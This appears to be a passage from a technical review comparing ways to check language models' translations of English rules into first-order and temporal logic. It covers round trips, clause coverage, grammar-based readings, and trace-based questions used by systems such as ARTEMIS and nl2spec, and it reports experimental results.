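Clause coverage varied a lot between models. On ProofWriter, it accepted 53.0% of correct formulas with Qwen and 81.9% with Phi. The scoring penalizes missing conditions heavily. In one example from the prompt, a description that omits "blue" from "If something is rough and blue then it is warm" scores 0.4, well below the cut-off.

TF-IDF and two-way inference rejected most of the correct formulas on ProofWriter and LongFaithCheck. The TF-IDF cut-off of 0.75 was fairly lenient for VeriTrans, where two thirds of the specifications reached it, so some of the poor result here may come from using a cut-off taken from different material. On PrOntoQA, however, TF-IDF separated correct from incorrect formulas better than the formal round trip did, with a balanced accuracy of 64.0% against 55.2%.

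### Does the formal check add anything to a text comparison?

The combined check accepts the formulas that pass both two-way inference and the formal round trip. Subtracting its acceptance rates from those of two-way inference therefore gives the share of formulas that passed inference but failed the formal comparison. The table shows this share for wrong and correct formulas, along with the formal round trip's overall rejection rate for wrong formulas.

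| Test set and model | Wrong formulas rejected, overall | Wrong formulas rejected, after passing inference | Correct formulas rejected, after passing inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, Qwen | 22% | 19% | 7% |
| ProofWriter, Phi | 32% | 51% | 6% |
| ProofWriter, Mistral | 47% | 73% | 12% |
| PrOntoQA, Qwen | 17% | 19% | 8% |
| PrOntoQA, Phi | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| PrOntoQA, Mistral | 25% | 26% | 12% |

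With Qwen, and with all three models on PrOntoQA, the formal comparison caught only about a fifth to a quarter of the wrong formulas that inference had missed. But with Phi and Mistral on ProofWriter, it caught half to three quarters of them and rejected few correct formulas.

Silent corrections would explain the difference if Phi and Mistral often described a wrong ProofWriter formula as the more natural rule it came from and Qwen rarely did. Clark and Katz don't check the descriptions for this.

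Even where the two checks complemented each other, the combination wasn't a good filter. Two-way inference had already rejected about 65% of the correct formulas, and the combined check's best balanced accuracy on ProofWriter was 63.0%. A formal round trip after clause coverage might do better, but the experiments don't include that combination.

### Mistakes that models made themselves

Models' own mistakes are often less tidy than deliberate edits, so in the second test all three models translated the sentences into logic, and the checks were run on their translations. The benchmark's formulas served as references, with allowance for differences in the spelling or grammatical form of predicate names.

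The table gives each check's highest balanced accuracy across the three models. Choosing the best model after seeing the results makes the checks look slightly more accurate than they are.

| Check | PrOntoQA | RuleTaker | ProofWriter | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73.4 | 61.0 | 65.1 | 53.4 |
| Clause coverage | 71.1 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 63.9 |
| Two-way inference | 68.0 | 71.3 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
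| TF-IDF | 64.8 | 66.0 | 61.6 | 58.2 |
| Formal round trip | 72.2 | 70.4 | 86.0 | 58.3 |
| Combined check | 73.3 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 56.6 |
| Syntax check alone | 58.0 | 80.2 | 89.2 | 77.9 |

A program that accepts every well-formed formula, whatever its meaning, beat every other check in the table on ProofWriter and LongFaithCheck and came second on RuleTaker (last row). The formal round trip's 86.0% on ProofWriter therefore may not be a real recovery.

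This is because small models write many malformed formulas. The reported accuracies imply that about 78% of the wrong translations were malformed on ProofWriter, 60% on RuleTaker, 56% on LongFaithCheck and 16% on PrOntoQA. A formal round trip rejects all of these because a solver can't parse them. The direct judges could accept them, and on ProofWriter Qwen must have accepted at least a third. Anyone using a direct judge would run a parser first, so the table makes direct judges look worse than they would be in practice.

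PrOntoQA has the fewest malformed formulas and is the best dataset for comparing the two kinds of mistake. The next table gives the percentage of wrong formulas that each check rejected with Qwen. The second column is calculated from the reported accuracy and balanced accuracy.

| Check | Deliberate edits | Models' own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 98% | 68% |
| Clause coverage | 98% | 44% |
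| Formal round trip | 17% | 51% |

On the models' own mistakes, the formal round trip rejected more wrong formulas than clause coverage did, and it accepted 94% of the correct ones. So the check can be useful on real translations despite its poor result on deliberate edits, and a judge's near-perfect score on deliberate edits can be a poor predictor of its performance in use.

One possible reason is that a sentence that is hard to translate once is also hard to translate again, as the Texas results suggested. Another could be naming conventions. For example, if the benchmark uses a single predicate for "real number", RealNumber(x), and a model's translation has Real(x) ∧ Number(x), the reference check marks the translation wrong. A description of the translation would still mention a "real number", so it would pass a text comparison. But a retranslation that follows the convention would return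 RealNumber(x), and the formulas would differ. How serious such a mistake is depends on whether the software that uses the formula can handle it. Clark and Katz don't sort the mistakes by type, so the share of each is unknown.

### Comparing a formula with readings of the sentence

Clark and Katz ran these experiments to compare the checks with their own method. Their method is also a formal comparison, but it compares f with formulas derived from the original sentence, x, instead of from a back-translation, so it can test step 1, which a formal round trip leaves out.

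The method has four stages.

1. The English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists built by hand, analyses the sentence. An ambiguous sentence gets several analyses.
2. A second program works out the possible scopes of words such as "every", "some" and "not" in each analysis.
3. Fixed rules convert each resulting reading into a first-order formula and match its predicate names with those in f.
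4. Z3 tests whether f is equivalent to any of these formulas.

The method reaches its verdict without using a language model. It accepts f if any reading matches. It rejects f only if the search is complete and none of the readings it could convert matches. Otherwise it abstains, for example because the sentence has too many analyses or Z3 ran out of time.

#### Ambiguous sentences

"Every student read a book" has two readings:

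∀y(Student(y) → ∃x(Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

∃x(Book(x) ∧ ∀y(Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

The first formula allows the students to have read different books, while the second requires one book that they all read. A benchmark with a single reference formula would reject one of these, and so would a round trip if step 3 chose the other reading. Clark and Katz accept both formulas, and cite an audit of two collections in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate formula.

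#### Near-perfect scores on selected sentences

The grammar-based method made no errors on the deliberate edits in any of the three sets. On the models' own translations, it agreed with the reference in 99.7% of cases on PrOntoQA and LongFaithCheck, 99.9% on RuleTaker and 100% on ProofWriter.

The ProofWriter figures depend on which sentences were included. When Clark and Katz ran the method on all 8,049 correct pairs, it accepted 77.8% and abstained on the rest. The test on models' translations used only 4,602 sentences, chosen because the method supports their grammar. The test with deliberate edits started from 4,297 formulas described as "certified correct". If the method itself certified them, it was bound to accept them all, but its rejection of every edited copy is still informative.

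The remaining 52 errors were all wrong acceptances involving scope. In five, the sentence had the form "Some A does something to every B", which people read in two ways. In another five, it had the form "Some A is not P", and the method accepted a formula meaning that no A is P. In the other 42, it had the form "As are not B", and the method accepted a formula meaning only that not every A is B.

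Clark and Katz point out that accuracy rises to 100% if all these readings count as legitimate, but they acknowledge that people wouldn't normally intend the last two kinds. The difference matters for rules, because a system that turned away one minor and admitted all the others would satisfy "Minors are not eligible" on the accepted reading.

#### A narrow range of English

The method covers plain statements with properties, relations, quantifiers, negation and some conditionals. It excludes words of obligation and permission like "must" and "may", most relative clauses, and most statements about time. The consent rule and most statutes are well outside its range. Long sentences are also generally a problem, because they can have thousands of analyses and the number of possible scopes grows very fast.

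Each domain also needs its own profile, a set of rules for converting readings into that domain's notation. RuleTaker, for instance, treats "the cat" as the name of an individual, while PrOntoQA has a predicate for being a cat. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write the profiles and tested them partly on cases from the benchmarks. The scores therefore measure how well the method can work after it has been adjusted to a domain, and a new rulebook would need the same adjustment.

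Abstentions leave more questions unanswered when a conclusion depends on several sentences. Clark and Katz used the method to filter translations for an automatic reasoner, which answered a question only if every premise and the question itself had passed. All its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions on ProofWriter, 56.7% on PrOntoQA and 70.2% on RuleTaker. Without a filter, the reasoner answered 89.8% of the ProofWriter questions and got 85.2% of those right.

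The method's readings can also help correct a formula. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected LongFaithCheck translations and gave a model up to three attempts to repair each one. When told only to try again, the model fixed 4.8%. A short diagnosis raised this to 22.8%, and showing the model the nearest readings as formulas raised it to 62.6%, although that comes close to supplying the answer. Adding counterexamples from Z3 didn't help further.

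### Would stronger models change the results?

The experiments have three weaknesses as a comparison of existing checks. The models were small and old, the checks were adaptations, and the experimenters were proposing a rival method. Adaptation matters most for clause coverage, because in the original system Liu and colleagues also give the judge the Java method's signature, arguments and documentation. The sentences tested here, such as one about otters, have no equivalent information.

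These objections apply less to the result for the formal round trip on short sentences. A badly built round trip would fail to return correct formulas, but this one returned over 90% of them. The problem was that it returned wrong formulas almost as reliably. A stronger model should return more of both correct and wrong formulas, so the results for long sentences would probably move towards those for short ones.

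The results for the direct judges are the most likely to be out of date. The judges that Amster and colleagues tested in 2026 did far better on mathematical statements than Mistral and Phi did here, and the strongest gained almost nothing from a back-translation.

#### Frontier models on statutes

Among studies that use frontier models, the study of Texas statutes comes closest to this comparison, since it runs a formal round trip and two-way inference on the same rules. It has no reference formulas, so it can measure how much the two checks agree but not which is right more often.

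The two kinds of comparison often disagree. Amrollahi and colleagues pooled the results of all their repair methods and found that the inference model labelled x and x' "Equivalent" in 42.4% of cases where the formulas agreed and 38.4% of cases where they didn't. The difference was clearer for "Contradiction", which the model chose in 6.1% and 13.2% of those cases respectively. An "Equivalent" label is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the formulas will agree.

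#### Repeated translation in temporal logic

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared text and formal signals on temporal logic with newer models. GPT-5.2 wrote the translations and back-translations, and GPT-5.4 judged them. The formal signal came from translating the same sentence five times and measuring how many of the formulas were equivalent to one another, not from a round trip. A round trip does nearly the same thing when step 2 restores the original wording.

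The table gives AUROC, which here is the chance that a wrong formula is rated more suspicious than a correct one. STL (signal temporal logic) extends LTL with time limits and measured quantities.

| Signal | LTL | STL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five translations | 0.606 | 0.655 |
| Judge compares x with x' | 0.693 | 0.634 |
| Direct judge | 0.651 | 0.630 |
| Embedding similarity of x and x' | 0.585 | 0.585 |
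| Average of the first two | 0.712 | 0.706 |

None of the signals is strong, but the text judge and formal agreement worked better together than either did alone. In STL, 77.8% of translations were wrong when repeated attempts disagreed. When the attempts agreed, 37.5% were still wrong because the model made the same mistake each time. The back-translation judge could detect some of these errors, with an AUROC of 0.600.

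In one such comparison, the rule was that if one event happens, another must hold throughout the period from 3 to 12 time units later. The formula instead applied the if-then condition only between 3 and 12 units from the start. The back-translation showed this difference, and the judge gave it 40 out of 100 for time constraints.

The simplest LTL formulas, with at most two atomic propositions, were the hardest to check. Formal agreement scored 0.556 on them and the back-translation judge 0.558, both close to guessing. Almost all the errors were confusions between operators (52.9%) or mistakes of scope or nesting (41.9%), much like the near misses for the consent rule. On formulas with four or more propositions, formal agreement scored 0.646 and the back-translation judge 0.803.

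The labels limit how well any signal could do. Wang and colleagues found 114 sentences that the benchmark pairs with conflicting reference formulas. Their equivalence test also handles only certain rearrangements, such as reordering the parts joined by "and", so it may mark some equivalent formulas as wrong.

#### When most translations are right

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) also compares back-translation with a formal method, on mathematics in Lean. Its formal method tests what a prover can derive from a statement and doesn't translate the statement back into logic, so the comparison doesn't bear directly on round trips.

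*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests only a judge, using Lean translations by two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the judge's rejections were unfounded. A review attributed 50 rejections to the judge (32), to defects in the original statements (11) or to both (7). It estimated that the rejections included at most about one real error by GPT-6 Astra and four by Claude Opus 5.5.

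This follows partly from arithmetic. If 2% of translations are wrong, and a judge rejects 95% of the wrong formulas and 10% of the correct ones, only about 16% of its rejections will be right. The problem is worse for the formal round trip, where only about 4% of rejections would be real errors at Qwen's rates for deliberate edits on ProofWriter.

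## How can a disagreement between formulas be checked against the original rule?

When two formulas disagree, a solver can return a counterexample, but the counterexample doesn't show which formula matches what the rule's author meant. In the first "until" case, where f used W and f' used U, someone who knows the rule can choose between them by answering a question about the counterexample: "A user withdraws consent and never renews it, and the agent never sends data again. Has the agent obeyed the rule?" The answer is yes, so f' is wrong, and f is consistent with this answer.

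Such questions bring the original rule, x, into a comparison that otherwise leaves it out. They could also keep correct formulas from being counted as failures. In the human check on the Texas statutes, most of the failures were correct formulas.

### From a counterexample to a question

The method has four steps.

1. **Collect candidate formulas.** A round trip supplies f and f', and a language model can write more. Even a short phrase can have several translations. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, list four for "signal READY holds": ready now, ready at the next step, always ready, and ready at the next step exactly when ready now.
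2. **Find a trace on which the candidates disagree.** The program in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) tries all short traces first, and builds automata only if none of them works. It can also leave out traces that could never occur in the system's environment.
3. **Turn the trace into a scenario.** A program can replace w with "the user withdraws consent", and so on.
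4. **Ask a person whether the rule allows the scenario.** Every candidate that gives a different answer drops out. The process repeats until no trace separates the remaining candidates.

The table applies this to the consent formula and its three near misses. Each step of a trace is one day.

| Scenario | Correct formula | U version | R version | Version without G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user withdraws consent, then nothing happens | allows | forbids | allows | allows |
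| The user withdraws consent. The next day the user renews it and the agent sends data | allows | allows | forbids | allows |
| Nothing happens on day 1. The user withdraws consent on day 2, and the agent sends data on day 3 | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows |
| As in the second scenario, but the user withdraws again on day 3 and never returns | allows | forbids | forbids | allows |

Each of the first three scenarios separates one candidate from the rest, so finding the right formula could take three questions. Starting with the last scenario takes two, because it divides the candidates evenly and one more question decides between the remaining two. But that scenario is harder to judge, since it combines data sent on the day of renewal with a user who never comes back.

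### How ARTEMIS chooses its traces

LTLTalk, an earlier system, shows the user a trace that satisfies only one of the two candidate formulas that a language-processing model rates most likely. Choosing among n candidates this way can take n − 1 traces. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, which is designed to use fewer and simpler traces.

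To reduce their number, ARTEMIS looks for the trace that splits the candidates most evenly between those that allow it and those that forbid it. Ideally, each answer removes half of the candidates. In one example, ARTEMIS gets from nine candidates to one in three answers. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight possibilities, so at least one of the nine would need a fourth answer.

It isn't always possible to divide the candidates evenly. If no trace satisfies more than one candidate, a "no" removes at most one of them. Mendoza and colleagues argue that such cases become vanishingly rare as the number of candidates grows, but they count all possible sets of candidates equally, and a model's translations of a single rule are not a random set.

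To simplify the traces, ARTEMIS divides the requirement into parts. Under one autopilot requirement, the system "shall latch an autopilot pullup" when sensor readings exceed a limit while the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed. This does not specify when the pull-up must start or how long it must last. A language model separates the circumstances, the trigger and the response, and writes candidates for each in FRETish, a restricted form of English that fixed rules convert to LTL. The user first confirms that the parts preserve the whole requirement.

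ARTEMIS then shows traces for one part at a time, so the traces for the response include only the pull-up. The other variables can be left out because they can take values that make them irrelevant. Suppose nothing ever fails and the readings exceed the limit only at step 1. Then "whenever the readings exceed the limit without a failure, pull up at the next step" is true exactly when the autopilot pulls up at step 2, so the user only has to judge that shorter condition.

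#### Does it find a correct formula more often?

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements with expert-written formulas. The last two columns show its accuracy divided by that of the best alternative.

| Dataset | Requirements | Subject | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 121 | A medical ventilator | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| Robotics | 46 | Robots and people working together in the nuclear industry | 1.57 | 1.73 |
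| LMCPS | 15 | Aircraft control, from Lockheed Martin | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| DeepSTL | 14 | Driving, robotics and electronics | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Thales | 22 | An indoor positioning system | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| All | 218 | | 1.57 | 1.43 |

The headline figure of 1.57 is the result with Gemini. A translation counted as a success if at least one of ten candidates was equivalent to a formula that experts found plausible. The figure therefore measures how often the list contains an acceptable formula, which a method based on questions needs, rather than how often the first candidate is right. On DeepSTL, the lead with Gemini is a single requirement.

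The alternatives included direct prompts with and without a list of formula templates, nl2spec, SynthTL (built by Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel), and an adapted version of NL2TL, which replaces technical phrases with placeholders before translating. Two others used fine-tuned models.

The test suits ARTEMIS, because every requirement has an acceptable formula that ARTEMIS's restricted English can express. SynthTL could not divide 101 of the requirements in the necessary way and got none of them right. ARTEMIS got 61.4% of those 101 right with Gemini and 26.7% with GPT-4.1. But the prompt with templates had access to the same kinds of formula, so the choice of requirements can't explain ARTEMIS's whole advantage.

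#### Does it save work?

A program simulated the user by accepting or rejecting each trace according to an expert's formula, so no people judged the traces. Mendoza and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the candidates so that an acceptable one was always available.

Under these conditions, ARTEMIS needed up to 10.83 times fewer traces than LTLTalk, the only system in this comparison. (The paper's conclusion gives 10.38, probably because two digits were swapped.) On average, it needed 1.74 times fewer, or 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates. The maximum for any requirement was 11 traces with ARTEMIS and 93 with LTLTalk. ARTEMIS's traces also involved fewer variables, 3.33 on average, but were slightly longer, at 3.1 steps compared with 2.61. Generating them took 19 seconds on average and 41 minutes in the worst case.

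The experiment therefore counts questions but doesn't measure how long people take to answer them or how often they get them wrong. It also assumes that checking the parts takes the user negligible effort, without timing the check.

### Matching phrases to parts of the formula

A trace can show that a formula is wrong without showing which words the translator misread. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) makes such misreadings visible by pairing phrases from the sentence with pieces of the formula. The user can add, delete or edit these pairs before the model translates again.

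One sentence in the test is "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert who wrote it meant that b must be true now or at the next step, but the tool translated it as requiring b exactly two steps later. Changing the piece paired with "b must hold in the next two steps" to "b or X b" corrected the whole formula.

Codex translated 16 of the 36 sentences correctly at first, and 31 after at most three rounds of edits. But Cosler and colleagues made the edits themselves, and the experts had already supplied the intended formulas. The result shows that a few edits are often enough for someone who knows the intended formula, but an ordinary user might not notice what needs editing.

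Users of nl2spec also still have to read logic. If the tool paired "does not send data unless the user gives consent again" with ¬s U c, a user who takes U to mean "unless" would approve the pair. The language model that assembles the final formula can also combine correct pieces incorrectly.

### Are traces easier to judge than formulas?

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), the study behind the benchmark of the same name, tested people with some experience of LTL. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The last row is calculated from counts of identifiable misconceptions, so it may slightly understate the errors.

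| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Describe a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

In all three groups, people did best with traces. The tasks used different questions, so the gaps between tasks are approximate. Almost half of the errors on traces (40 of 82) came from confusing U with W.

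The way traces were written also caused errors. The 57 students read traces as strings of letters in brackets, and 13 of them showed confusion about the notation. Greenman and colleagues switched to pictures for the later groups.

Whole specifications are even harder to check. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formulas in signal temporal logic would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. On average, they were right 45% of the time. They also tended to approve what they were shown, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. A reviewer with this tendency would be poor at catching a faulty formula.

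ARTEMIS requires comparing a trace with an English rule, and neither experiment tested exactly that task. The task needs no knowledge of U or W, so it should avoid some of these errors. It may introduce others, since people can also disagree about what "until" means in English.

A single wrong answer eliminates the correct formula. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 11 answers are right is 57%. Asking fewer questions reduces this risk, as long as the questions don't become harder. Asking a second person about the decisive scenarios would also help.

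### Letting a language model answer

A language model can do this check instead of a person. *Divide and Translate* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to choose between first-order translations of logic puzzles. The solver Z3 finds a situation in which the first candidate is true and the second is false, and GPT-4o decides whether that situation fits the original sentence. The program then repeats the test with a situation in which only the second is true.

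One of their sentences is "Juan must share a locker." An earlier system translated it as "some child has the same locker as Juan", which is always true because that child can be Juan himself. The correct formula requires a different child. The two formulas differ when Juan has a locker to himself, and a reader with no training in logic can see that this breaks the rule.

Ryu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a formula. The table shows the percentage of problems their system solved with each, on questions from the American law school admission test (AR-LSAT) and on grid puzzles (ZebraLogic).

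| Choice of formula | AR-LSAT | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o reads the formulas and picks one | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| Any formula from the largest equivalent group | 61.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o judges separating situations | 62.8 | 75.4 |

GPT-4o was no better than chance at choosing between formulas, but did much better when it judged concrete situations. However, taking the most common answer gave most of the same improvement without GPT-4o's judgement. Judging situations solved only two more of the 231 test questions and three more of the 240 puzzles than taking the most common answer did. A newer model might judge situations more accurately.

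*NeuroSTAR* (2026) applies a similar idea to temporal logic on finite traces, using two panels of language-model judges. Their verdicts identify traces that a formula should newly allow or forbid. The system uses these traces to revise the formula, so the final formula may differ from all the original candidates.

### When every candidate is wrong

Questions about traces can only help someone choose among the existing candidate formulas. If every candidate has lost its G operator, they may all be equivalent, in which case no trace distinguishes them and NeuroSTAR's checks pass without testing anything. A round trip with an inherited error also produces no question.

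The check can also select a wrong formula when the user answers correctly. Suppose the only candidates for the consent rule are the U and R versions. The user correctly accepts the scenario in which consent never returns, which eliminates the U version. The R version is then selected without anyone asking about data sent on the day of renewal. Ryu and colleagues' procedure likewise always returns a formula, even when the model's verdicts rule out both of the last two candidates.

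Generating more candidate formulas makes it less likely that all of them are wrong, but doesn't rule it out. In the tests of ARTEMIS, Gemini wrote up to 1,000 candidates for each requirement and was told not to repeat earlier ones. For 14.22% of the requirements, about 31 of the 218, none was acceptable. A real user could have answered every question about these requirements correctly and still ended up with a wrong formula or none.

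One precaution is to test the surviving formula against altered copies, such as ones with W changed to U or with G removed. Each copy that isn't equivalent to the original formula gives the user a new scenario to judge. If the user's answer contradicts the surviving formula, the search has to continue.

### When the rule doesn't settle the case

Sometimes the original rule doesn't determine whether a scenario is allowed. For example, the consent rule doesn't specify whether the agent may send data on the day the user renews consent, so whoever accepts or rejects that scenario is adding to the rule. This may be fine if that person wrote the rule, but an engineer formalizing a statute has no authority to decide what it leaves open.

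Such gaps can be common. The experts who prepared the ARTEMIS datasets found as many as 64 plausible formulas for a single ventilator requirement. The simulated user always followed one of them, so it always had a definite answer. A real user might guess, or switch between readings from one question to the next, and so eliminate every formula the experts would accept.

Allowing a third answer, "not specified in the rule", would avoid forcing a choice between the other two. This answer wouldn't eliminate any candidate formulas, but it would give the rule's author a specific case to decide.
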